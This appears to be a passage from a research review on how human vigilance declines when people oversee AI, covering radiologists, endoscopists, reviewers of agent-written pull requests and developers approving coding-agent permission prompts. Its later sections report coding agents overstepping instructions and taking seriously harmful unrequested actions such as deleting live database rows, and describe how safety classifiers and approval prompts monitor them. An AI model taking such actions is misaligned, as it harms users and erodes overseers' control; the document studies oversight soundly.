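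Other scans may be more tiring to read than mammograms. Each breast MRI scan, for example, contains more images. *Optimising the diagnostic accuracy of First post-contrAst SubtracTed breast MRI (FAST MRI)* describes a study in which readers of a quick form of breast MRI had fewer false alarms but also fewer hits in larger batches, and overall accuracy tended to get worse beyond 50 scans.

It is less clear why the threshold rises. Someone who reads thousands of mammograms a year already knows that cancer is rare, yet her threshold rises in each session and comes down again afterwards. Craig's idea that observers start out expecting too many signals therefore does not fit these readers well. After at least eight hours away, readers began by recalling about 5% of women. In sessions that began after any break of 20 minutes or more, the starting rate was 4.7%, so short breaks seem to reset the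 threshold only partly.

Backmann and colleagues suggest that a long run of normal images lowers a reader's expectation of finding cancer in the next one. This would explain the daily reset if recent cases influence readers more than their knowledge of the average cancer rate. Similarly, a reviewer of AI outputs might know that 2% are faulty and still, after 50 sound ones in a row, become harder to convince that the next one is faulty.

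### Colonoscopy before and after AI

If an AI system does part of the looking for months, people may become worse at doing it themselves, which researchers call deskilling.

During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist looks for adenomas, growths in the large bowel that can turn into cancer. Detection software marks suspicious spots on the video as she works. The usual measure of her performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which she finds at least one adenoma or cancer.

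*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced AI software for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. It compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the software was introduced with those done on AI-free days in the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

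Their detection rate without AI fell from 28.4% (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4% (145 of 648), a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The difference remained after adjusting for patients' age and sex.

The comparison was not randomised, however, and Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme at the same time, on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists for diagnostic examinations. The number of examinations in the study, with and without AI, rose from 795 before to 1,382 after. The extra patients may have been less likely to have adenomas, and the records lack a referral reason for more than a third of the patients in the main comparison.

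Age alone cannot explain the fall. Endoscopists found adenomas in 35.6% of patients aged 60 or over and 14.8% of younger ones, so the share of older patients would have had to drop by about 29 percentage points to account for it. The median age fell only from 62 to 59. Unrecorded differences are harder to rule out. The centres with the highest detection rates at the start also had the largest falls. Budzyń and colleagues acknowledge that this could partly be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by results closer to the average.

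The detection rate in colonoscopies done with AI was 25.3%, higher than on AI-free days but lower than before the centres had AI. Budzyń and colleagues think this may mean that randomised trials exaggerate the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group have already come to rely on it. But both rates would also have been lower if the later patients had fewer adenomas, and the data are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

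### What a detection rate leaves out

Even if AI caused the fall, deskilling is only one possible mechanism. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that endoscopists became less motivated, less focused and less responsible when working without AI, which sounds more like reduced effort than lost ability.

Suppose that 400 of every 1,000 patients have an adenoma. At detection rates of 28.4% and 22.4%, endoscopists found adenomas in 284 of these patients before AI and 224 after. Suppose also that before AI, they removed only harmless tissue from 120 of the other 600 patients. The table shows three ways this fall in detection could have happened.

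| | Adenomas found (of 400 patients) | Harmless tissue removed (of 600 patients) | Inspection time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 284 | 120 | Normal |
| After, higher threshold | 224 | 64 | Normal |
| After, lower sensitivity, same c | 224 | 198 | Normal |
| After, about a fifth of the bowel not inspected | 224 | 95 | Probably shorter |

Laboratory reports on removed tissue would therefore help identify the cause. In this example, the share of removed growths that turn out to be harmless rises if endoscopists have lost sensitivity, falls if their threshold has gone up, and stays about the same if they are searching less thoroughly.

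Withdrawal time, the time an endoscopist spends inspecting the bowel while pulling the camera out, would help to confirm the last of these, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it. They did collect laboratory findings on the growths that endoscopists detected. Their main results cover only adenomas and cancers, but researchers may be able to calculate the share of harmless growths from the existing records.

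Other researchers already use both measures to study AI-assisted colonoscopy. According to *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, the software increases removals of harmless polyps by about 11% to 39% but adds less than a minute to withdrawal time. Some of its benefit may therefore come from making endoscopists more willing to remove what they see. *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening* notes that the extra removals can add laboratory costs and cause anxiety without preventing any cancer.

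The size of the missed growths is another clue, because a person who isn't looking misses large growths as often as small ones. In the Polish study, the average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, stayed at about 0.06 per colonoscopy. But there were too few of them to show whether endoscopists missed only the less conspicuous growths. Even a fall of a fifth, in line with the fall in the overall detection rate, would have been within the margin of error.

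### Replies and a later trial

In a 2025 letter published under the same title as the Polish study, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues propose "skill reallocation" as a better description. When software reliably spots polyps, doctors may get less practice at spotting them and pay more attention to exposing the whole bowel lining or deciding what to do about a growth. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this safe only if hospitals preserve the skills needed when the software fails or misleads. In another letter, Asaf Levartovsky and Uri Kopylov worry that doctors learn to look for the software's markings instead of polyps. They cite an experiment in which endoscopists' eyes travelled a shorter distance when AI was on, although this does not show how endoscopists search when it is off.

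Budzyń and two colleagues replied that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, not to settle the matter. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, had also warned against blaming AI alone.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists before they had AI, while they had it, and after it was removed. Across 5,013 colonoscopies, they measured how often the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

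| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The less experienced group found more polyps while using AI. After both groups stopped using it, neither group's rate differed significantly from where it started, once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Three of the experienced endoscopists had improved and three had got worse.

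This is reassuring, but it doesn't refute the Polish result. For experienced endoscopists, the odds of finding a polyp after AI were 0.93 times the odds before (confidence interval 0.76 to 1.12). The Polish estimate was 0.69 (0.53 to 0.89). The intervals overlap, so both studies are compatible with a moderate loss. The experienced Norwegians also gained nothing measurable from the software, and people who never relied on it would have had little reason to lose their skills.

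The timing also differed, because the Polish endoscopists were alternating between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that deskilling may fade after the software is gone. If so, a change in how people search on AI-free days seems at least as likely as a loss of ability, though a lost skill might also return with practice.

Pedersen and colleagues recorded withdrawal time, but only for patients from whom endoscopists took no tissue, so they left it out of their main analysis. They also counted polyps by size without waiting for laboratory results, so a harmless polyp counted as a success. Their polyp rate could stay constant even if endoscopists found fewer adenomas and more harmless polyps.

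They also discuss a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues, in which detection without AI did not decline after clinics introduced the software. Endoscopists who already had high detection rates improved further, though over three years they might have improved anyway. *Augmentation or erosion?*, an October 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, found direct evidence of lost skill after exposure to medical AI only in the Polish study.

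The proposed remedies assume different causes. Van de Sande and colleagues recommend regular work with AI switched off and separate audits of performance with and without it. Practice would help doctors whose ability has faded, while those who can still recognise adenomas but search too briefly might benefit more from a minimum inspection time. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which the same doctors would work both with and without AI. Those trials could distinguish the causes if they recorded withdrawal times and removals of harmless tissue alongside the adenomas found.

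## Reviewers of AI-written pull requests

Unlike the mammogram readers and endoscopists, many software developers now check AI systems' work every day, and anyone can look up their decisions on public projects.

Most projects handle new code through pull requests, which are proposed sets of changes that other developers can read and discuss before someone merges them into the main version of a program. On the code-hosting site GitHub, a reviewer can comment on particular lines, then submit a review marked "approve", "request changes", or "comment", which gives feedback without a verdict.

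AI coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin can write a change and open the pull request. *AIDev* (2026) describes a dataset of 932,791 such pull requests. Its most detailed subset covers 33,596 of them, from 2,807 projects with at least 100 stars, a rough measure of popularity on GitHub. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that 61% of this subset received no review at all and that AI tools alone reviewed many of the rest. People reviewed only about 16% of the subset.

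### A rise in approvals

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) used these records to ask whether people approve more agent-written code as they gain experience reviewing it. They selected the 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten pull requests from agents over seven months in 2025. Together, these people submitted 11,429 reviews, with a median of 17 each. The researchers put each person's reviews in order, divided them into tenths, and pooled everyone's first tenth, second tenth and so on.

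| | First tenth | Last tenth |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | 27.9% | 42.4% |
| Request changes | 11.2% | 5.6% |
| Comment only | 60.9% | 52.0% |
| Inline comments per review | 1.01 | 0.79 |

The approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points, change requests halved, and inline comments fell by 22%. Many reviewers contributed to the rise in approvals, not just a few enthusiasts. Between the first and second halves of their reviews, 52% became more approving, 28% less approving, and 20% did not change.

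The median time between the opening of a pull request and its review also rose, from 3.9 hours in the first half of people's reviews to 13.5 hours in the second. A pull request can wait overnight, unlike an agent's request for permission to run a command, so the increase doesn't show that anyone read for longer. Yu and colleagues suggest that reviewers may have built up a backlog.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have had good reason to trust the agents more. They may have deliberated for longer under a growing workload and then approved anyway. Or they may have habituated, which here means approving by reflex after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues favour habituation, mainly because comments fell as approvals rose. They acknowledge that they had no direct measure of the agents' code quality, and that approving more would be rational if the code had improved.

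The approval rate is also hard to interpret because it is a share of reviews, not of pull requests, and one pull request can go through several rounds of review. Kraishan (2026), in *Not All Agents Are Equal*, counted an average of 3.6 human reviews per Copilot pull request, and *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) reports that people exchange 11.8% more rounds over AI-written code than over human-written code. If a reviewer comments twice on each pull request and then approves it, a third of her reviews are approvals. If the agent later needs only one comment to get the change right, that share becomes half. Her approval rate would rise even though she eventually approved every pull request in both cases.

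### What the controls rule out

Yu and colleagues found that the median number of changed lines in the agents' pull requests stayed almost the same. That makes it less likely that reviewers were simply getting easier work, but size is a poor measure of quality because a 60-line change can be right or wrong.

They also tried to separate experience from the date. For each of 343 reviewers, they fitted a model that predicted approval from the review's position in that person's sequence and its date. On average, position predicted approval and the date hardly did. But a person's later reviews always have later dates, and a typical reviewer's 17 reviews provide little data for separating the two.

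Experience can also improve the code that a person gets to review. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026) explains that a project's maintainer assigns Copilot an issue, a written description of a bug or missing feature, and Copilot writes the change and opens the pull request. A maintainer who reviews the result is judging a response to her own instructions, and after a dozen attempts she may have learned which tasks to give the agent and how to describe them. If so, she would approve more of its pull requests as she gained experience, regardless of the date, even if she reviewed them the same way. Yu and colleagues do not report how often the reviewer had also set the task.

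This possibility fits some of their other results. Only Copilot showed a clear rise in approvals, of 9.1 points (95% confidence interval 5.8 to 12.3). The estimates for Devin, Codex and Cursor were smaller and compatible with no change. Among people who had reviewed pull requests from more than one agent, approvals rose by about 9 or 10 points for Copilot, Codex and Devin. Yu and colleagues think this similarity points to a change in the reviewers rather than in one agent's code. But the agents' developers all released updates during 2025, and someone who gets better at setting tasks would get better code from every agent.

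The most useful control is a set of 11,415 reviews of human-written pull requests that the researchers collected from the same projects. In January, reviewers approved agents' code 30.7% of the time and people's code 37.8% of the time. By June, the rate for people's code had dropped to 29.1%, about 10 points below the rate for agents' code. The rate for people's code was 22.2% in July, but that figure comes from only 207 reviews, and sampling error alone gives it a range of about 17% to 28%. The June figure is more reliable, and it is enough to make it unlikely that reviewers became more lenient in general.

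Comparing approval rates for agent-written and human-written pull requests doesn't help distinguish habituation from better code, because either could raise approvals for agents alone. The comparison may also be skewed. If developers began to hand routine changes to agents, the changes they still wrote themselves would have been harder on average, and reviewers would have approved fewer of them. Too few people had reviewed enough code in both periods for the researchers to follow the same individuals.

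### Fewer comments

The argument for habituation depends on reviewers' comments. Reviewers whose approval rate rose most also tended to cut their comments most, with a correlation of −0.556 between the two changes. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that reviewers were putting less effort into inspection.

Part of that correlation probably arises because a reviewer who approves a change usually has little to say about it, while one who requests changes has to explain what is wrong. A reviewer who approves more often will therefore write fewer comments per review, even if she reads as carefully as ever.

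This effect could be large. Suppose that throughout the seven months an approval had an average of 0.1 inline comments, a comment-only review 1.19, and a change request 2.3. Applying these constant rates to the outcomes in the table above gives 1.01 comments per review in the first tenth and 0.79 in the last, which accounts for the entire observed fall. The fall could therefore have happened without any reviewer putting less effort into any kind of review. The three rates are invented to fit, but they are plausible, and researchers could calculate the real ones from the same records. If late approvals had fewer comments than early approvals, and late change requests fewer than early ones, the case for declining effort would be much stronger.

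The number of comments depends on more than how closely reviewers check the code. Duma and colleagues classified 28% of human comments on agents' pull requests as instructions to an AI tool, for example to fix a failed check. Reviewers also have less to comment on when the code contains fewer faults.

*Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), a follow-up by the same lead author, examined the comments themselves. Their average length was 17.6 words in the first tenth and 17.5 in the last. Measures of vocabulary, technical detail and requests for action showed no clear trend. So when people did comment, they seem to have been about as specific as before. This is weak evidence against habituation, because a person who skims may notice fewer things but still describe them properly.

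The first paper also wrongly assumes that a reviewer with well-founded trust would approve more but inspect just as closely. A rational reviewer who expects fewer faults would inspect less closely because she has less to gain from looking for them, like the operator who should glance less often at a reliable gauge. Both explanations therefore predict reduced effort.

Reviewers may also have started out too suspicious. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, most said they initially trusted AI-authored pull requests less than human-authored ones. If that distrust was excessive, some of the later leniency would be a correction, much as Craig proposed for watchkeepers who begin by expecting too many signals. However, the survey recorded self-reported trust rather than how people review.

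### Four ways to reach 42%

An invented example shows how little we can conclude from the approval rate. In it, a reviewer sees 1,000 changes, of which 800 are faulty in the broad sense that they need more work before anyone should approve them. Any review other than an approval counts as a flag. At first, she flags 695 of the faulty changes and 26 of the 200 sound ones, so she approves 279, matching the approval rate for the first tenth in the study. In each of the later cases, she approves 424, matching the rate for the last tenth.

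| Case | Faulty changes approved | Sound changes approved | d′ | c | Faulty share of approved | Sound share of flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 105 of 800 | 174 of 200 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 38% | 4% |
| Late, higher threshold | 233 of 800 | 191 of 200 | 2.25 | 0.57 | 55% | 2% |
| Late, lower sensitivity, same c | 299 of 800 | 125 of 200 | 0.64 | 0.00 | 71% | 13% |
| Late, a fifth approved unread | 245 of 800 | 179 of 200 | 1.76 | 0.37 | 58% | 4% |
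| Late, better code, same reviewer | 79 of 604 | 345 of 396 | 2.25 | 0.00 | 19% | 9% |

Lower sensitivity raises approvals here, although it lowered them in the earlier example where only 10% of outputs were faulty. As a reviewer becomes less able to tell faulty pull requests from sound ones, her approval rate moves towards 50%, which is an increase if she began at 28%. Her d′ would have to fall by more than two thirds to produce the change, so lost sensitivity is the least likely of the four possible causes to have produced it alone.

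If the code improved, the reviewer approves 50% more changes than before but fewer faulty ones. In the other three cases, she approves more than twice as many faulty changes as before.

An auditor could estimate the last two columns by examining a sample of approved changes and a sample of flagged ones. The share of approved changes that are faulty falls only if the code has improved. The share of flagged changes that are sound helps to separate the other three possibilities, as the share of removed growths that are harmless would for the endoscopists. It falls with a higher threshold, rises with lower sensitivity and stays the same with lapses.

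### Experiments with known faults

Experimenters can get around the lack of a measure of code quality by choosing the faults themselves. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) reports an experiment with 86 Python programmers. An assertion is a line of code that states what must be true when a function finishes, and raises an error if it isn't. Each programmer judged ten assertions written by language models, about half of them wrong. One wrong assertion, for a function that lists the elements two lists have in common, looked plausible but raised an error if the first list contained a shared element twice.

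The programmers correctly judged 74% of the correct assertions and 49% of the incorrect ones. If an incorrect assertion is the signal, the hit rate is 49% and the false-alarm rate is 26%, giving a d′ of about 0.62 and a c of about 0.33. They were poor at telling incorrect assertions from correct ones, and they leaned towards approval. They were about equally confident in both kinds of judgment. Plain-English explanations did not improve accuracy overall, and poor explanations made people more confident than no explanation.

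This was how people performed before months of exposure could have dulled them. The researchers limited the number of items to ten because people in a pilot study began to lose attention after that. The assertions came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the results may not apply to the faults of newer models.

Two other experiments tested whether a label that mentions AI changes how people review code. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) had 447 Microsoft engineers review four pieces of code, three of which contained planted bugs. Some descriptions included a note that the author had used AI. The note did not change the engineers' ratings of the code or the number of comments they left, but labelling the author as junior lowered the ratings. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves. If experience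 had made them lenient towards AI code, the AI label might have led to higher ratings or fewer comments. However, the label described a human author with AI help, not an autonomous agent, and some engineers may not have noticed it.

Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs people found. They noticed that some engineers left no comments, even on code with planted bugs, and partway through the study they began requiring at least one comment per review.

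*Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eyes of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed human-written code, some of it falsely labelled as written by an AI tool. They looked at the labelled code for longer, by as much as 60% for one complex passage. But their eyes jumped just as far between stopping points, which suggests that they scanned it no more closely, although many had said they reviewed AI code more thoroughly. The researchers did not measure how many faults the reviewers found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

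### Long reviews and late files

A pull request often changes several files, and GitHub lists them alphabetically. In *First Come First Served* (2022), Fregnan, Braz and colleagues tested whether file order affects how often reviewers find bugs, using human-written code. They planted two bugs in a five-file change and gave it to 106 people, swapping the first and last files for about half of them. When the file with a mishandled borderline case came first, 34 of 56 people found the bug (61%). When it came last, 18 of 50 did (36%). For the other bug, a missing "break" statement, the difference was smaller and could have been due to chance. People had the first file on screen for an average of 8.6 minutes and the last for 6.1.

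The same bug became harder to find only because of its position, so these misses look like those of people who stop searching an X-ray image early. However, Fregnan and colleagues analysed detections and not false alarms, so reviewers may also have wanted more evidence before reporting a bug by the fifth file.

On real projects, the effect of file order seems to be small. *Does Order Matter?* (Rahman, Codabux and Roy, 2026) examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether each file was later involved in a bug fix. The share of files that were rose from 56.7% in first position to 61.5% in thirtieth. Alphabetical order also sorts files by kind, so reviewer fatigue may not explain the whole gap. With each additional file in a pull request, the odds that any given file would receive a comment fell by about 8.7%. Files with more comments were no less likely to need a later bug fix, which is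 another reason to be careful about treating comments as a measure of scrutiny.

Nobody seems to have analyzed a file's position in the pull request together with the reviewer's experience. Doing so could show whether the experienced reviewers in the AIDev records had started skimming long pull requests or approving pull requests without reading them at all.

### Tracing faults back to the approval

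Yu, Liu and Zhang write that defect rates after merging would be the cleanest test of whether reviewers had become worse. Other researchers have measured these rates for the AIDev pull requests but have not linked them to reviewers' experience.

Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that repaired a merged one. They used a language model, checked against human judges, to decide whether each candidate fixed a problem that the merged change had introduced. Within 30 days, 4.5% of agents' merged changes had received such a fix, and the odds of needing one were 1.62 times as high as for human-written changes in the same projects.

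The results differ when measured by reverts, where a developer undoes a change. Kraishan found revert-style commits within 90 days for 11.5% of human-written changes, 14.5% of Devin's and 6.1% of Codex's. Yet Codex had the highest rate of verified fixes among the five agents in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues. The two studies used different sets of projects, and Kraishan identified reverts from the messages attached to later edits of the same file. This method misses rewrites that the messages don't mention and may pick up reverts of some other change. Whether reviewers appear to have let more faults through could therefore depend on the measure used.

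The samples are also small. If the tenths in Yu and colleagues' analysis are equal in size, the first contains about 320 approvals and the last about 485. At a rate of 4.5%, those would lead to about 14 and 22 verified fixes, too few to distinguish a moderate decline in reviewing from chance. Comparing the first and second halves of people's reviews, with roughly 1,700 and 2,100 approvals, would probably let researchers detect a rise in that rate to 6.5%, provided that each approval led to a separate merged change.

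These comparisons favour recent approvals because there has been less time to discover their faults. To reduce this bias, Takerngsaksiri and colleagues tracked every change for the same 30 days. Half of the fixes in that period came within the first week, but a fixed window still misses slow ones. The bias is probably smaller for reverts, because people tend to undo a change soon after it visibly breaks something, though they also revert sound code when plans change. It is largest for security fixes, because vulnerabilities can go unnoticed for years. A reviewer's latest approvals would therefore look safest even if she had stopped reading the code.

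Later defects also reveal only what reviewers missed. To estimate false alarms, and so d′ and c, someone has to judge the changes that reviewers rejected. Rejection doesn't reliably show that a change was faulty. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) attributed only 35.7% of 353 rejections of agents' pull requests to a visible failure by the agent. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) found that many unmerged pull requests had been abandoned without meaningful human review. Merging doesn't reliably show that a change was good either, according to *Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026), which ran an automated code checker on 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents.

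The most direct remedy is blind re-review. Independent developers would examine a random sample of approved and flagged changes from early and late in each reviewer's sequence, without knowing the original decision, the date or the reviewer. They should see the version the original reviewer saw, because agents often revise a change after a comment. Since they would not wait for faults to surface, recent changes would not look better just because their faults had had less time to appear.

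That advantage would return in another form if the re-reviewers could read later bug reports. Early approvals have had longer to collect reports than late ones, so the early reviewing would look worse. Code that nobody merged has never run in the project and has no such reports. Some of its faults would therefore go uncounted, and some correct objections would look like false alarms. Hiding the reports avoids both errors, but then the re-reviewers have to find the faults themselves. If they did no better than Kaufman and Murali's programmers, they would misclassify so many changes that the differences in the table would mostly disappear. They would need more time than the original reviewers had, and tests they could run.

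## Developers supervising a coding agent

Developers review a pull request after the agent has finished, but many also supervise an agent while it works on their own computers, where it can edit files, install software and run commands. Before some of these actions, the agent stops and shows a permission prompt, which the developer approves or refuses. Each decision takes seconds, and a developer may make dozens or hundreds in a day. This is the kind of AI review closest to Mackworth's clock, because the developer sees a long run of harmless requests and an occasional dangerous one.

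### One dangerous command per session

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a large experiment with approval prompts in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic published the results to explain why Claude Code would stop asking users about most actions. In the new "auto mode", a classifier built on a language model checks the actions instead and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment.

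Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for what it presented as a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. None of the dangerous commands ran. Only 143 testers (13.6%) blocked the command. The rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length.

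Anthropic had a product change to justify, but the gap between 14% and 89% is too large for minor design choices to explain. The evidence for the fall from 17% to 5% is weaker. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the experiment cannot show any individual getting worse. It compares testers who saw the command early with others who saw it late, and only people with long sessions could see it late. People who approve everything by reflex may also get through more prompts than people who read each one, so the late group may have had a larger share of careless people from the start. Anthropic does not say how large that group was. If it had 200 testers, 5% would mean ten blocked commands, and sampling error alone would give a range of about 3% to 9%.

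The testers also worked in an environment built for the study, where a destructive command could not destroy anything of theirs. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners, and 82% said they were more likely to grant a permission request in a controlled or isolated environment. Some testers may have reasoned the same way, which would lower the hit rate throughout a session. The 13.6% figure is therefore a doubtful estimate of how well developers protect their own files.

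### What the harmless prompts would reveal

Anthropic reports how often testers blocked the dangerous command but not how often they refused harmless ones. Without that false-alarm rate, the fall in blocking from 17% to 5% fits all three explanations. For illustration, the table uses a 3% refusal rate for harmless prompts early in a session. Claude Code users refuse 3% of prompts in real work, but they are different people doing different tasks.

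| Case | Dangerous commands blocked | Harmless prompts refused | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the session | 17% | 3% | 0.93 | 1.42 |
| After 50 prompts, lower sensitivity | 5% | 3% | 0.24 | 1.76 |
| After 50 prompts, higher threshold | 5% | 0.5% | 0.93 | 2.11 |
| After 50 prompts, more lapses | 5% | 0.9% | 0.73 | 2.01 |

If testers still refused 3% of harmless prompts, they had lost most of their ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones. In that row, testers need the same strength of evidence as before, and c rises only because dangerous commands now look more like harmless ones, which moves the midpoint from which c is measured. If they refused only 0.5%, they could recognise danger as well as before but wanted more evidence before refusing. If they refused 0.9%, lapses explain the drop. They were reading only 29% as many prompts as at the start and approving the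 rest by reflex, which lowers both refusal rates by the same proportion.

A loss of sensitivity would be fairly easy to recognise, because the 3% refusal rate on harmless prompts would be several times as high as the other two rates. Distinguishing a higher threshold from lapses takes much more data. A higher threshold would produce about five refusals in 1,000 harmless prompts, and lapses would produce about nine. Researchers would need roughly 7,800 harmless prompts in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual significance level. With far fewer prompts, they would have the same problem with near-zero false-alarm rates as the watchkeeping experiments.

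Anthropic may already have enough data, in which case somebody would only have to count the refusals. If the 1,053 testers answered 20 harmless prompts each, they gave over 21,000 answers. 200 testers who each continued for 40 prompts past the fiftieth would be enough for the late period.

Even that count could mislead, because the last row of the table assumes that people skip dangerous and harmless prompts equally often. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 77% of respondents said they looked more carefully at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. A developer who glances at every prompt and reads the rest only when she notices a deletion will mostly skip harmless prompts. As she skips more, her false alarms fall faster than her hits, just as they would if her threshold had risen.

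Testers blocked 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that auto mode missed (5%) and 137 of the 937 that it caught (15%). A person who clicks without reading approves every command alike, so the difference probably comes from testers who were reading and found some commands more alarming than others. But if the commands were as clearly dangerous as Anthropic says, almost any professional who read one should have refused it, and a hit rate of 14% would mean that most testers were not reading even at the start. Using commands that ranged from subtle to blatant would have produced a psychometric curve, whose upper limit would show how often testers lapsed.

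Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both error rates for the classifier, which blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped its instructions. Those rates give a d′ of about 3.6 and a c of about 0.85, although 52 cases are few and the two sets of actions came from different sources. Because the classifier blocked so few ordinary actions, auto mode is unlikely to have caught so many of the testers' dangerous commands by blocking everything. But the same post describes auto mode as arguably a step backwards for anyone who reviews every action carefully.

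### Commands and plans

In real work, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent proposes before starting a task. Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users click through prompts by reflex.

The contrast shows that users are willing to object, but it is weaker evidence of how carefully they read commands. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer approves 99.9% of commands. A user may reject a plan, however, because she prefers another approach or forgot to mention something. Far more plans than commands are therefore worth rejecting, so a reviewer with good judgment would approve commands much more often.

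Approving nearly everything may even be reasonable for a developer who finds commands hard to judge. A d′ of 0.93, as in the table, is too low for any threshold to give good results. If one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and approving it is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless one, her best threshold is about 2.5, at which she blocks only about 2% of dangerous commands. If approving a dangerous command is instead 1,000 times as bad, her best threshold is about zero, at which she blocks 68% of dangerous commands but also refuses 32% of harmless ones, making the agent close to unusable.

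Anthropic's earlier post put the approval rate at 93%, so the share of refusals has more than halved. The agent may have improved, which is also a possible explanation for the pull-request approvals that Yu and colleagues studied. Users can also write rules that let certain commands run without a prompt. By June 2026, about half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had such rules for shell commands, and that share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks. Approval rates from different months are therefore based on different sets of prompts.

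Developers' own accounts suggest that some scrutiny fades. In a survey by Salerno and colleagues, 34% of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and 21% said they approved by default. About 48% believed they read requests carefully. People may not notice their lapses or may not like to admit them, so the real decline could be larger. "Less careful" could mean that developers no longer read requests that look harmless, that they worry less about the requests they do read, or both.

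Data from real sessions also suggest that some harmful actions get past manual approval. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. But users chose their own mode, and those who kept manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The comparison also covers whole sessions, so it does not show whether users missed more as a session went on.

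### Letting the agent run

Many developers eventually stop answering approval prompts. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share was over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often. Users with around 10 sessions stopped it in 5% of turns (a turn is one stretch of work by the agent), while more experienced users stopped it in about 9%.

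Anthropic interprets this as a change of method, with users moving from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong. The change is lasting, so it counts as drift in the broad sense, but it differs from the decline in a vigilance experiment. A developer who switches on automatic approval has stopped judging commands one at a time, which is different from raising her threshold for refusing them. A command-by-command measure would count every command as a lapse, but she may still catch harmful work in some other way.

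The rise in interruptions is weak evidence that experienced users object to the agent's actions more often. A new user who dislikes an action can refuse it at the prompt, which does not count as an interruption. For example, if each turn has three prompts, a new user who refuses 3% of prompts and interrupts 5% of turns objects in about 13% of turns. An experienced user who approves every prompt automatically and interrupts 9% of turns objects less often, although her interruption rate is nearly twice as high.

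Most interruptions may also have little to do with safety. Developers most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of cases). In another 17%, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Some corrections will have prevented damage, but the categories do not separate those from routine ones.

Stepping in late is good enough if the developer can undo what the agent has done. In a separate sample of agents built on Anthropic's models, only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. For the rest, objecting five minutes later may be nearly as good as refusing beforehand. An approval prompt would matter most before irreversible actions, such as deleting a database with no backup.

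It is also unclear whether individual users changed. Anthropic's analysis of automatic approval, published in February 2026, covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025. Anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day, and such heavy users may have preferred automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic notes that manual approval is the default, so some users may only have been adjusting the settings to their preferences. It adds that experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more interruptions. Following the same people from their first sessions would help show whether they changed. To learn whether their oversight got worse, researchers would also have to count the harmful actions that nobody stopped or reversed in time.

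### Checking the finished work

Developers who let an agent run unattended rely on checking the result. *Looks Fine to Me* tested how well they do this. Its 36 participants used a coding agent to write six short Python functions in two rounds of three. In each round, one function was correct, one had a defect that made the supplied checks fail, and one had a silent defect that the checks did not catch. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality.

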